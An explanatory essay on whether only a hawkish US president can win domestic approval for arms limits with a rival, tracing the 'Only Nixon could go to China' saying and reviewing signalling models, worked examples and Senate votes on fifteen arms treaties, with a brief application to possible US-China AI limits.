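# Whether only a hawkish US administration could sell arms limits with a rival

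## The claim, its origin and its three versions

The American political saying "Only Nixon could go to China" holds that a leader with a reputation for toughness can make peace with an enemy where a conciliatory leader would fail, because few people at home suspect the tough leader of weakness. It refers to Richard Nixon, a Republican who rose to prominence by pursuing Alger Hiss, an alleged Soviet spy in the State Department, and who as president travelled to Beijing in 1972 to meet Mao Zedong. Politicians and scholars have since applied the saying to arms control. If it is true, the kind of president in office determines which limits on weapons, or on artificial intelligence, the United States can agree with a rival.

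### Where the saying comes from

Nixon was among the first to make the claim. On 15 April 1971, in the week when an American table-tennis team was touring China, he telephoned Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, who had just briefed a journalist from *Newsweek*. In the transcript, the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 15 April 1971*, Nixon hopes that Kissinger mentioned that "no Democrat could have done it", because "frankly, the hawks trust me". Kissinger assures him that he did. Very little had been achieved by then. Nixon remarked in the same call that the United States had no relations with the Chinese at all, and Beijing had not yet invited him. The claim thus started as a line for the press, ten months before his trip to China, and it flattered Nixon himself. That does not make it false, but people who repeated it later in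 1971 may have been passing on what the White House was telling reporters.

The wording that stuck came from Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who told an interviewer in December 1971 that "only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon" could have made the break with past policy "and gotten away with it". He added that he had heard the point made before. As others repeated the claim, they dropped his "perhaps". The Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* treats the interview as the basis of the legend and follows its spread to Ronald Reagan, to the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin and to a *Star Trek* film in which Mr Spock cites it as an old Vulcan proverb.

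Reagan's presidency revived the saying. When he took office in 1981, he filled his national security posts from the Committee on the Present Danger, which had led the opposition to President Carter's arms control efforts. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that 32 of its members, including Reagan, were in the administration by November. Yet in 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, which eliminated a class of nuclear weapons. Commentators immediately drew the comparison with Nixon. In December 1987 the Los Angeles Times, in *GOP*, compared the treaty's conservative opponents with the group that had fought Nixon's opening to China.

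The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988, two days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Moscow (Los Angeles Times 1988). On 28 May, the columnist Russell Baker asked in the *New York Times* why better relations with the Communists required "conservative Red-baiters in the White House". *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) opens with his question, and much of the scholarship on the subject amounts to an attempt to answer it. Baker took the pattern for granted, though, and people remember Nixon and Reagan in this connection because they succeeded.

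### Hawks, doves and acting against type

A hawk is a leader who favours pressure and confrontation with foreign rivals, while a dove favours cooperation and compromise. Hawks act against type when they seek cooperation, as do doves when they seek confrontation. The saying concerns hawks who seek cooperation.

Analysts cannot test the claim if they label leaders hawks or doves by the agreements those leaders reached. If signing an agreement makes a leader a dove, then the Reagan of 1988 counts as a dove, no hawk ever signs anything, and the claim is false by definition. The claim becomes true whatever happens if an analyst instead decides that a dove who wins approval for an agreement must have been tough after all. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) points to the related problem that the labels stop meaning anything if leaders regularly act against type.

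The remedy is to classify a leader as a hawk or a dove using evidence that predates the agreement, so that the label doesn't depend on what the leader later signed. Goldfien looks for evidence of a leader's beliefs from before the leader took office and from the early period in power, before any rapprochement (better working relations between former rivals, short of friendship) began. For Reagan, that evidence includes his fight over communist influence in Hollywood, his attacks on President Ford's policy of détente in the 1976 primary, and his first press conference as president, where he called détente a "one-way street".

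Even so, how hawkish Nixon looks can depend on the date of the evidence. As late as 1966 he warned that "appeasement" of China over Vietnam would lead to a third world war. In October 1967 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China could not stay isolated for ever, but he opposed any rush to recognise it, trade with it or admit it to the United Nations. The Wilson Center reads the article as a shrewd adjustment to a consensus that was already shifting. On that reading, Nixon was still a hawk when he won the 1968 election, but less purely so than the saying implies.

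What leaders believe can also differ from what the public thinks they believe. Goldfien assumes that the two go together, which seems reasonable as a rule. But a leader who talked tough for years while privately wanting a deal would be known as a hawk without sharing hawks' reluctance to make one.

Party is a common but imperfect proxy for hawkish or dovish beliefs in the United States. Kreps and colleagues note that Democrats have historically supported arms control more than Republicans have, but some Democrats are hawks. Senators may also oppose a treaty simply to deny the other party's president a victory, and in Kreps and colleagues' formal model, observers can't always distinguish this motive from real hawkishness. Evidence that Republican presidents have had an easier time with arms control therefore doesn't establish that hawkishness was the reason.

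### What a president has to sell

Nixon's trip needed no vote in Congress, but the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, that means 67 in favour. One party seldom holds that many seats, so a president normally needs votes from the opposition. Presidents can also make international agreements without this procedure, although Kreps and colleagues point out that such agreements may still need ordinary legislative majorities to put their terms into effect.

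A later president may withdraw from either kind of agreement. The INF Treaty expired on 2 August 2019, after the United States had announced its withdrawal the previous October (National Security Archive, 2019). A two-thirds Senate vote therefore doesn't guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty, and a rival has to consider the next administration as well as the one it is negotiating with.

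An administration often has to persuade fewer people than the saying suggests. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, President Obama's nuclear arms treaty with Russia, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported it, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Kreps and colleagues cite this survey as their reason for leaving voters out of their account of ratification and concentrating on the president and Congress. Voters might trust a hawk more than senators do, or less.

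AI limits are binding restrictions, agreed between states, on developing or using certain AI systems. They could cap the computing power used to train a single system, ban building systems with particular dangerous abilities, or prohibit letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons, with inspections to check compliance. Talks, hotlines and joint declarations are not limits, since they oblige neither side to give anything up. The question concerns the United States and China because companies in these two countries build most of the leading systems, and each government has reason to fear that restraining itself would give the other an advantage. The two countries have no such limits yet, though Trump and Xi are due to meet in November 2026. Evidence on how an American president might sell them therefore has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from nuclear arms limits. The analogy is loose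 in at least one respect, since inspectors can count missiles but would find it harder to observe a training run inside a data centre. A senator deciding whether an AI agreement was safe might therefore have to rely even more heavily on the president's word.

### Three claims that people run together

Goldfien separates two things that a leader needs for a rapprochement: the ability to deliver it at home and the willingness to seek it abroad. On his account hawks have more of the ability and doves more of the willingness. The saying mentions only ability, and much of the confusion about it comes from sliding between the two. It helps to write the chance of an agreement as a product:

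*chance of agreement = chance that the leader seeks one × chance that the rival accepts × chance that the country approves*

The second and third terms each assume that the previous step succeeded. We can now say what each version of the saying commits its defenders to.

**Hawks give up less at home.** This is the most modest version, and it concerns only the last term. Kreps and colleagues argue that the useful question is what a dove would have to give up to get an agreement through as well. They suggest that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone to China, but would have had to give up more to do so. A president might have to agree to extra defence spending to win over a doubtful senator, lose popularity, or accept months of delay.

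Evidence would support this version if hawks conceded less than doves to win approval for similar agreements, or if surveys showed that people judge the same agreement to be safer when a hawk proposes it. Cases in which doves won approval while conceding just as little would count against it.

Real treaties are hard to compare because the opposition differs along with the president. A Republican president who brings home an arms treaty faces Democrats who mostly favor such treaties, while a Democratic president faces Republicans who are more doubtful. The Republican's treaty could therefore pass easily even if nobody trusted the president more. A hawk might also give cover to senators who already wanted to vote yes. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) predicted that Democrats would back Reagan's treaty and then present their support as proof of their own toughness. Trust, cover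 and an agreeable opposition could all produce the same Senate tally, so a lopsided vote is weak evidence for any one of them. Surveys can hold the agreement fixed and change only the leader, though they measure public opinion rather than senators' votes.

**Hawks reach more agreements.** This version does not follow from the claim that hawks win domestic approval more easily, because the number of agreements also depends on how often an administration seeks one and how often the rival accepts. Suppose a hawk seeks an agreement on 20 of 100 suitable occasions and wins approval for 90% of those, while a dove seeks one on 80 occasions and wins approval for 50%. If the rival always accepts, the hawk ends up with 18 agreements and the dove with 40.

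The rival may also respond differently to a hawk than to a dove, and there are arguments that each has the advantage. Mao told Nixon that he preferred rightists because they could do what the left only talked about. Goldfien takes this as a sign that foreign leaders value a partner who can win support at home. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a dove who faces a hawkish opposition at home has more bargaining leverage, because an adversary would rather deal with the dove than with a hawk in future negotiations and so has a reason to concede more now.

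Testing this version requires counting agreements across many leaders, including the years in which nobody tried to reach one. Approval rates for signed treaties are not a good test, because a cautious hawk may sign only treaties that are certain to pass. Raw counts can also mislead, because voters may choose hawks when relations with a rival are bad and doves when they are good. A difference in counts could then reflect those relations rather than the leader. If doves reached at least as many agreements as hawks under similar conditions, this version would be wrong, even if hawks won approval for each one more easily.

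**Only hawks can reach agreements.** This is the literal meaning of the saying, and popular writing often uses it in that sense. RealClearHistory's *Peace Through Strength?*, for instance, extends it to Nixon's 1972 visit to Moscow, which it explains by his hawkishness. A single dove who secured approval at home for a binding agreement with a rival would refute the claim, provided that the label "dove" was fixed beforehand. Supporting it is much harder, because that would take a long run of doves who tried and failed, preferably with terms that a hawk later got approved.

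For Nixon's own trip, the claim is about a Democrat going in his place, which never happened. Evidence can still help assess it by showing whether prominent Democrats wanted to go, whether Beijing would have received them, and whether voters punished those who argued for better relations. The Wilson Center disputes the claim on these grounds.

Scholars mostly avoid the strict form. Goldfien describes his theory as probabilistic and says he does not claim that doves in democracies can never achieve a rapprochement. A defensible claim lies between the strict form and the claim that hawks can win approval more easily. At moments of great distrust, approval might become so hard to win that no dove could get it, though a hawk still could. "Only a hawk" would then be true of that agreement at that time. Anyone defending the saying in this form has to specify the conditions in advance. Otherwise,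 they could attribute any dove's success to lucky timing and count any dove's failure as confirmation.

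## Formal models: why voters might trust a hawk's agreement more

Formal models are one way to specify those conditions in advance. Economists and political scientists set up a simplified world with a leader, some voters and an uncertain fact, and work out when a hawk's proposal would pass and a dove's would fail. Most of this work concerns approval at home, the last term of the product above. It assumes that voters can't check whether an agreement is safe, so they infer this from who proposes it.

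### Advice from a biased source

The idea has a precursor in research on advice. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Calvert asked how a rational decision-maker should use advice that takes effort to obtain and may be wrong. He found that consulting a source with a known bias can make sense, even if doing so takes no less effort than consulting a neutral one.

Suppose a president is inclined to buy a new missile and consults a general who recommends nearly every missile. The president learns little from a yes and goes ahead as planned, but a no is a strong reason to stop, because this general would hardly ever reject a good missile. A no from a neutral adviser would be weaker evidence, because that adviser rejects more missiles, including some good ones. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where an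 unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader that a proposal would do harm.

In the models of the Nixon saying, the leader acts as the adviser and the voters receive the advice. A hawk who recommends an agreement resembles the general who turns down a missile. The parallel is imperfect because voters must rely on whoever is in office, whereas a president can choose advisers.

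### Cukierman and Tommasi: voters who do not know the state of the world

The best-known model is in Cukierman and Tommasi's *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). They assume that voters know less than incumbents about the state of the world and are unsure of the incumbent's ideology. The working paper behind the article (Cukierman and Tommasi 1995) contains two models, one of a referendum and one of an election.

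In the referendum model, the simpler of the two, a country in a territorial dispute must decide whether to give up land, take more, or do nothing. How much a concession would contribute to peace depends on circumstances abroad. These strongly favour concessions with probability *p*, strongly favour expansion with the same probability, and favour neither with probability 1 − 2*p*. The leader learns which is true, perhaps from intelligence reports, but voters know only the probabilities. The leader then either does nothing or proposes a concession or an expansion of size *x*, which voters accept or reject.

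Everyone wants a policy close to their own ideal, which is the sum of a fixed taste and the effect of circumstances. The median voter's taste is 0, the hawk's is *c* and the dove's is −*c*, with higher numbers meaning more land. Circumstances shift everybody's ideal by the same amount, *a*, in whichever direction they favour. Cukierman and Tommasi solve the model for one kind of leader and obtain the other by symmetry. For a hawk to have the advantage, three conditions must hold:

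- *a* − *c* > *x*/2. When circumstances favour a concession, they do so strongly enough that even the hawk wants one.
- *c* > *x*/2. Leaders' tastes are strong enough that they follow them when circumstances favour neither side. A dove will then propose a concession that the median voter would not want.
- *p* < 1/3. Circumstances that call for a concession are fairly rare.

Under these conditions the hawk proposes a concession only when circumstances call for it, so voters who see the proposal can be certain it is warranted, and they approve. A dove also proposes a concession in neutral circumstances, so voters who see a dove's proposal put the chance that it is warranted at *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.2, that is 0.2/0.8, or one in four. Voters approve only if the chance exceeds one half, so they reject the dove's proposal, even when circumstances do favour a concession and they would have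 gained from it.

The advantage reverses when a leader proposes expansion. Voters believe a dove who proposes it but doubt a hawk, just as they doubt a dove who proposes limits. Cukierman and Tommasi liken the hawk's problem to crying wolf. In this account, credibility depends on both the leader and the policy, and a hawk has no general reputation for being right.

The first of the three conditions guarantees that the hawk will propose a concession whenever one is warranted. It therefore assumes that the hawk is willing to concede, an assumption the saying also leaves out. If the hawk's taste for land is too strong (*c* larger than *a* − *x*/2), the hawk never proposes a concession, even though voters would have trusted the proposal completely.

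In the election model, the incumbent commits to a policy before the vote, while the challenger chooses one after winning. Voters know roughly where each party stands, but not how much a shift in the incumbent's policy reflects new circumstances and how much it reflects a struggle within the party. When a hawkish incumbent moves towards peace, the policy gets closer to the political centre, which wins votes. But some voters also conclude that the world has become safer, which makes the dovish challenger more attractive.

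The first effect outweighs the second when party struggles vary more than circumstances do, because voters then attribute most of the shift to the party and revise their view of the world only a little. Doves are then more likely than hawks to carry out modest concessions but less likely to carry out very large ones, which remain rare under either. Cukierman and Tommasi find such reversals more likely when the parties are close together, when politicians care a great deal about holding office, and when there is little doubt about where the median voter stands.

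The hawk succeeds for somewhat different reasons in the two models. In the referendum model, voters learn everything from the hawk's proposal, whereas in the election model the hawk gains votes because voters learn fairly little from it. Popular versions of the saying use only the first reason, although Nixon in 1972 was seeking re-election and had no referendum to win.

Cukierman and Tommasi's examples include Menachem Begin, who returned the whole of Sinai to Egypt after ten years of opposing any trade of land for peace, and his Egyptian counterpart, Anwar Sadat. They add Nixon but concede that including him stretches the application. Their other examples come from economics, such as Carlos Menem, the Peronist president who opened up Argentina's economy. They also cite a survey by John Williamson and Stephan Haggard in which right-wing governments carried out only 3 of 13 market reforms,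 two of them under military dictatorships. The survey fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because a share of successful reforms doesn't show how many governments of each kind tried. Cukierman and Tommasi themselves also mention Margaret Thatcher as a plain counterexample.

### Cowen and Sutter: voters who do not know what kind of issue it is

Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, assume instead that voters can't tell whether an issue depends on information or on values, while politicians can. If it depends on information, everyone could agree on a policy if they all knew the facts. If it depends on values, no facts would bring agreement.

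If a left-wing president announces that an accommodating policy would serve everybody, voters on the right can't tell whether the facts support it or the president is acting on left-wing values. A right-wing president who makes the same announcement doesn't hold those values, so right-wing voters can infer that the issue depends on information and that the facts favour the policy. Politicians in this model care about both policy and re-election, and Cowen and Sutter conclude that the paradox can hold if citizens vote retrospectively, judging presidents on what they have already done.

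In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, by contrast, voters must decide before they see any results. Nixon's trip to China needed no prior approval, so retrospective voting describes it reasonably well. An arms treaty needs the Senate's approval before it can take effect, which makes it closer to their referendum.

Cowen later restated the argument in *Candidate selection in an “only Nixon can go to China” world* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He counts the opening to China as a "knowledge issue", because hawks could be persuaded that it would help defeat communism, which they already wanted. He contrasts this with moving money from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to Head Start, which serves poor young children. He doubts that a signal from anyone could persuade the elderly that this was in their interest.

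Arms limits raise questions of both information and values. A hawk's approval could help settle whether inspectors would catch a violation, which is a question of information. But whether the United States should accept equality with a rival is largely a question of values, and senators who reject equality on principle have no reason to change their minds because a hawk accepts it. The hawk's advantage should therefore be largest where the dispute is about verification.

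Both models also tend to imply that what the hawk gets through is good policy. A post on Econlib objects to this part of Cowen and Sutter's argument. Suppose one party likes a foolish policy, and the other would loudly attack it if it were proposed. The policy is most likely to pass if the second party adopts it, because its usual critics are then proposing it. A hawk's agreement might pass in the same way, with doves in favour on principle and hawks reluctant to attack their own president, even if nobody has learned that the agreement is safe.

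### A worked example

These invented numbers show how the inference works and how much it leaves out. Suppose a deal with a rival has a 40% chance of being safe, and the president knows whether it is but voters don't. A hawkish president proposes a deal in 60% of safe cases and 5% of unsafe ones. A dovish president proposes one in 95% of safe cases and 60% of unsafe ones. Voters know these rates and approve a deal only if they think it is at least 60% likely to be safe.

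After a proposal, voters should divide the chance of a safe proposal by the chance of any proposal:

*hawk: (0.4 × 0.60) / (0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.27 ≈ 0.89*

*dove: (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60) = 0.38 / 0.74 ≈ 0.51*

The hawk's deal passes and the dove's fails, even if the texts are identical. The difference of 0.38 is a credibility gap, the extra doubt a dove faces at home when claiming that an agreement is safe. Voters can have this doubt without thinking the dove is lying, because they know a dove would also make deals in many unsafe cases and they can't tell which case they are in.

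The model can also include an endorser, an informed legislator who tells colleagues that an agreement is safe by approving it. In this example, the endorser is completely honest and approves only safe agreements. The table shows how often each outcome occurs on 100 occasions.

| | Hawk alone | Dove alone | Dove with endorser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deals proposed | 24 | 38 | 38 |
| Unsafe deals proposed | 3 | 36 | 36 |
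| Voters' belief that a deal is safe | 0.89 | 0.51 | 1.00 once endorsed |
| Safe deals approved | 24 | 0 | 38 |
| Unsafe deals approved | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Conditions are safe on 40 of the 100 occasions. The hawk makes a deal on 24 of these, and the dove with an honest endorser makes one on 38. The hawk is better at persuading voters, but the endorsed dove makes more safe agreements and no unsafe ones. Real endorsers have their own interests and may ask for something in return, which Kreps and colleagues address in their model of endorsers and side payments.

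The result also depends on how much voters distrust the rival to begin with. With the same habits and threshold, a dove's deal passes without an endorser if voters initially put the probability that conditions are safe at about 0.49 or higher. A hawk's deal passes at about 0.11 or higher. Between those two figures, only a hawk can sell a deal without an endorser. Below them nobody can sell a deal, and above them either president can. The "only a hawk" saying should therefore hold best when distrust is serious but not total.

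### Schultz: what happens after the first offer

The example ends with the vote. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two periods and adds an opposition party and an adversary that the country distrusts. The government first decides whether to risk cooperation. Voters then choose between the government and the opposition, and the winner deals with the adversary in the second period. Voters can therefore use an offer of cooperation to guess how the politician who made it would behave after the election.

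In this setting, hawks are better placed at home to start cooperating. Voters who already suspect that a dove is too trusting will take an early offer as confirmation, and they may turn to the opposition for protection. With a hawk, voters worry instead that the leader will refuse to cooperate even with an adversary that has become trustworthy, and an offer eases that worry.

The advantage belongs mainly to moderate hawks, who are suspicious but would cooperate with an adversary that kept its word. Extreme hawks wouldn't want to cooperate even then. The two may sound alike in speeches, so a moderate hawk has an electoral reason to make an offer that an extreme hawk would dislike making. The first condition in the referendum model also excludes leaders so hawkish that no circumstances would move them. On these accounts, the most promising leader is a moderate hawk who wants the deal and is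 still hawkish enough to reassure voters.

Making cooperation last is a separate problem, and some of the incentives favour the dove. An adversary has more reason to reciprocate with a dove because it can expect the dove to keep cooperating after the election. It may also reciprocate before the election to keep a hawkish opposition out of office, the same incentive that gives a dove bargaining leverage in Clare's argument. A hawk who made an offer to look moderate might drop it after the election.

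Turnover has the opposite effect. If the dove loses the election, a hawkish successor may end the cooperation, whereas a dove who succeeds a hawk has little reason to. Whether a dove's or a hawk's cooperation lasts longer therefore depends heavily on whether the dove is re-elected, and an adversary can make re-election more likely by returning the dove's first gesture.

### How far the assumptions hold

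Cukierman and Tommasi assume that leaders know more than voters, because intelligence services report to the head of government and ordinary citizens rarely gain enough from gathering information to justify the effort. This seems right for the details of an arms agreement, since a president can read classified estimates of how well the United States could detect cheating. The assumption is weaker for a rival's intentions, which a president may also be guessing at. In that case, a hawk's proposal shows that the hawk believes the rival will comply, and voters should trust the proposal only as far as they trust the hawk's judgement.

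The hawk's advantage should also shrink as other informed people speak up. If voters could see that conditions were safe, it wouldn't matter who proposed the deal, and an honest, informed endorser has nearly the same effect. Under these models, hawks should therefore benefit most from technical agreements that few outsiders can assess, which has some bearing on AI.

**The worked example assumes that voters know the leader's type.** But voters learn about leaders largely from campaign speeches, and candidates choose their words to win. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics*, model politicians who use campaign rhetoric to signal their preferences, and find that less popular types try to pass as more popular ones. They don't discuss hawks, but the same incentive would apply wherever toughness wins elections, because a dove could campaign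 as a hawk and then gain a hawk's credibility. Past votes and decisions are harder to fake than speeches, which is one reason to prefer a leader with a long record.

Voters trust a hawk's reversal because they can think of no reason for a hawk to propose a deal except that it is safe. But a hawk might want a diplomatic success before an election, a place in the history books, or trade that benefits political allies. Nixon's remarks to Kissinger in April 1971 show that he was already thinking about the credit he would get.

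With the invented numbers, if private motives raised the hawk's rate of proposals in unsafe cases from 5% to above about 27%, voters' belief would drop below 0.6 and the hawk's deal would fail as well. Voters can therefore suspect the hawk of some self-interest and still trust the deal, but not if they believe this president would sign almost anything.

In Cukierman and Tommasi's election model, policy reversals become more likely the more politicians value office, so an observer who sees a hawk make peace can't rule out that the hawk did it to win votes. Voters who fully understood this would discount the hawk's proposal, though perhaps not by enough to reject it.

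The models establish only that it would be reasonable for voters to draw these inferences, while survey experiments show whether real people do.

### Does the label lose its meaning?

The worry that labels lose their meaning if leaders regularly act against type also applies to the models. The hawk's advantage depends on hawks seldom making peace. If hawks learn that peace offers win approval and votes, they will make more of them, and voters will eventually notice that "hawks" sign agreements as often as anyone else. On this view, a hawk's agreement would then no longer be more credible than a dove's.

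In Cukierman and Tommasi's models, hawks make large concessions only in extreme circumstances, which are rare, so reversals are rare too. The rarity of those circumstances, rather than the hawk's self-restraint, limits reversals. This holds as long as hawks wait for such circumstances, which private motives put in doubt.

A second reply is that how often hawks make deals matters less than whether they make them in safe cases. If the hawk in the example proposed a deal in every safe case, and still in only 5% of unsafe ones, there would be many more agreements, yet voters' belief that a proposed deal was safe would rise from 0.89 to 0.93. Hawks damage their label by making deals in unsafe cases, not by making deals often, although voters may need years to find out whether a deal was sound.

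The hawk label can also be wrong fairly often and still be informative. Suppose that some of the politicians whom voters regard as hawks propose deals exactly as doves do, and that voters know how many but not which ones. With the numbers above, a supposed hawk's deal still passes until about 55% of supposed hawks behave this way. These figures are invented, and different ones would change the threshold but not the general point.

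Kreps and colleagues raise a different objection, that earlier accounts treat leaders as bound by their type. In the worked example, voters put the probability that a dove's deal is safe at 0.51, and the dove can raise it only by finding an endorser. Yet that belief depends on the dove proposing deals in 60% of unsafe cases. If voters knew the rate to be 42% or less, the dove's deal would pass too. Doves therefore have good reason to look selective, for instance by publicly walking away from a bad offer. However, restraint helps only if voters see it, and they usually see nothing when a president quietly declines to open talks.

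## Senate votes on arms treaties: what Republican and Democratic presidents paid for ratification

A dovish president whose restraint goes unnoticed can look for an endorser, who will usually want something in return. Kreps and colleagues model this bargain and look for it in the history of American arms treaties. They conclude that a dovish president can get a treaty through the Senate but must pay a ratification premium, meaning side payments beyond those a hawk would have to make. These are usually military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

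### A Senate that can't tell whether a treaty is safe

The model has three American players: the president, who negotiates the treaty; the pivotal legislator, who is the senator whose vote completes the two-thirds majority; and the endorser, who is a defence specialist in the Senate. In a safe world the rival will make the cuts it promises, and in an unsafe one it will sign the treaty but keep its weapons. The president and the endorser know which world they are in, while the pivotal legislator knows only how likely each is.

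All three want to consume more at home and to win a larger share of whatever the two states compete for abroad. Kreps and colleagues write each person's satisfaction as

*U = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + f)*

where *m* is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military and *f* is the rival's share. The parameter γ (gamma) measures hawkishness, or how much a person values the international prize relative to consumption. In an appendix, Kreps and colleagues show that the spending level a person likes best is √(γ*f*) − *f*, which rises with γ.

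An example with invented numbers shows where the dove's problem comes from. Suppose the country spends 24% of its resources on the military and the rival spends 16%. A hawk with a γ of 1.44 would like to spend 32%, while a dove with a γ of 0.64 would like to spend 16% even if the rival cut nothing. A treaty then commits both sides to cut spending by a quarter, to 18% and 12%. Compared with having no treaty, each person gains or loses as follows.

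| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (γ = 0.64) | +0.060 | +0.015 |
| Pivotal senator (γ = 1.20) | +0.060 | −0.025 |
| Hawkish endorser (γ = 1.44) | +0.060 | −0.042 |

If the rival complies, everybody gains equally, because the military balance stays the same and the country saves 6% of its resources. If the rival cheats, the dove still gains a little, because he wanted lower spending anyway. The pivotal senator knows this, so she can't treat the dove's signature as evidence that the treaty is safe. A president as hawkish as the endorser would sign only if the rival were going to comply, so that president's signature would show her that the treaty is safe. This explains why doves sign more unsafe deals than hawks do, which the earlier worked example assumed.

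Kreps and colleagues sort presidents into five types according to the cuts they want:

- A hawk refuses even the smallest cut that the rival would accept, so there is no treaty.
- A moderate hawk would rather cut less than the rival requires, but will go that far if the world is safe.
- A moderate wants cuts that both the rival and the Senate would accept, and proposes them.
- A moderate dove wants deeper cuts than the Senate would approve, and settles for the deepest it would.
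- A dove would sign that same treaty even in an unsafe world.

In this model, only the dove has a credibility gap. The Senate approves the treaties of moderate hawks, moderates and moderate doves without needing an endorser, and of these three the moderate dove obtains the deepest cuts. The model therefore supports the saying less than the paper's title might suggest. As in the earlier models, pronounced hawks obtain no cuts, and a president can be well to the left of the Senate without having to concede anything extra for ratification.

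A dove who refuses to make side payments can either limit the treaty to modest cuts that a hawkish endorser would back anyway, which the Senate then approves, or propose deeper cuts without an endorsement and risk defeat. Senators must sometimes reject these unendorsed treaties, because if they always approved them, the dove would start submitting unsafe ones.

### Why a bought endorsement still informs

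A dovish president can also use side payments to win support for a treaty. Kreps and colleagues argue that senators can still give weight to an endorsement they know the president has bought, because the endorser demands more in return for endorsing an unsafe treaty.

In the example above, suppose the endorser belongs to the opposition and would gain 0.08 from denying the president a victory. If the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 0.06 to the endorser, so a side payment of 0.02 is enough. If the rival will cheat, the side payment has to cover both the forgone gain and the harm to the country, about 0.12 in total. Senators who see a small side payment can infer that the treaty is safe, and they reject a treaty that needed a large one.

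This argument holds only if senators know roughly what the endorser would demand in each case. That seems plausible for a colleague they have worked with for years, but they could easily misjudge how badly the endorser wants the president to fail. The concession also has to be visible and respectable. Kreps and colleagues think a favour unrelated to defence would look unseemly and undermine the endorser's claim that the country is safe, so they expect presidents to offer weapons programmes.

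A president also has to give less to win the endorser's support than to win the pivotal senator's directly. The endorser already knows whether the world is safe, but the senator doesn't, so a president with a good treaty would have to offer the senator more than a president with a bad one would be willing to offer. A dovish president who makes a deal with the endorser ends up proposing the cuts that someone halfway between the two in hawkishness would choose.

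Political polarisation increases the concessions needed for ratification because it moves the pivotal senator further from a Democratic president and raises what opposition senators gain from the president's defeat. If that gain rose from 0.08 to 0.10 in the example, the concession the endorser requires in the safe case would double, from 0.02 to 0.04. Kreps and colleagues expect polarised politics to leave Democratic presidents with smaller cuts, larger side payments and more reason to bypass the Senate through executive agreements.

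The model simplifies the rival's role by giving the foreign government no strategy, so it accepts any treaty that includes enough American cuts. In reality, a dove might point to a hawkish Senate to get better terms abroad, and then need fewer side payments at home. Kreps and colleagues reply that endorsers can't commit to not asking for more after the signing. A rival might also refuse a treaty if it expected the side payments to offset the American cuts, although Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered.

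### Fifteen agreements

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, some of which other countries also joined. The table gives their list with a few corrections.

| Agreement | What it covered | Signed | President | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 76% |
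| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in space | 1967 | Johnson (D) | 88–0 | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1968 | Johnson (D) | 83–15 | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defences | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Long-range missile launchers | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 100% |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Large underground tests | 1974 | Nixon (R) | 98–0 | 100% |
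| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Large non-military explosions | 1976 | Ford (R) | 98–0 | 100% |
| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | 1979 | Carter (D) | No vote | – |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 1987 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 91% |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | Non-nuclear forces in Europe | 1990 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 90–4 | 90% |
| START I | Long-range nuclear forces | 1991 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | 88% |
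| START II | Further cuts to these forces | 1993 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear tests | 1996 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 7% |
| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | Deployed long-range warheads | 2002 | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads | 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 33% |

Kreps and colleagues date New START to 2009 and put Democratic support for it at 90 percent. But Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00298* gives the signing date as 8 April 2010, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows all 56 voting Democrats in favour, along with 13 of 39 Republicans. For SORT, the table by Kreps and colleagues gives a 94–0 vote in 2002, but their text gives 95–0 in March 2003. The later date fits the press reports they cite.

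Some of their voting years appear to be the years in which treaties entered into force. They date the START I vote to 1994, but according to Woolf (2015), in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, the Senate gave its consent in 1992 and the treaty entered into force in 1994. They date the Non-Proliferation Treaty vote to 1970, which is when that treaty took effect, according to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*. The START I error leads them to mark the treaty as one that the Senate approved under a president of the other party, although George H. W. Bush was still in office in 1992. Their date for START II is right. The Senate approved that treaty by 87–4 on 26 January 1996, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 619* (1996).

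The Senate eventually approved all nine agreements that Republicans signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. This difference is consistent with the saying, but with so few agreements it could be due to chance. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 15 agreements, the probability that both would have been Democratic is 6/15 × 5/14, or about 0.14. This is Fisher's exact test, and the conventional threshold for statistical significance is a probability below 0.05. Kreps and colleagues also report no significant difference.

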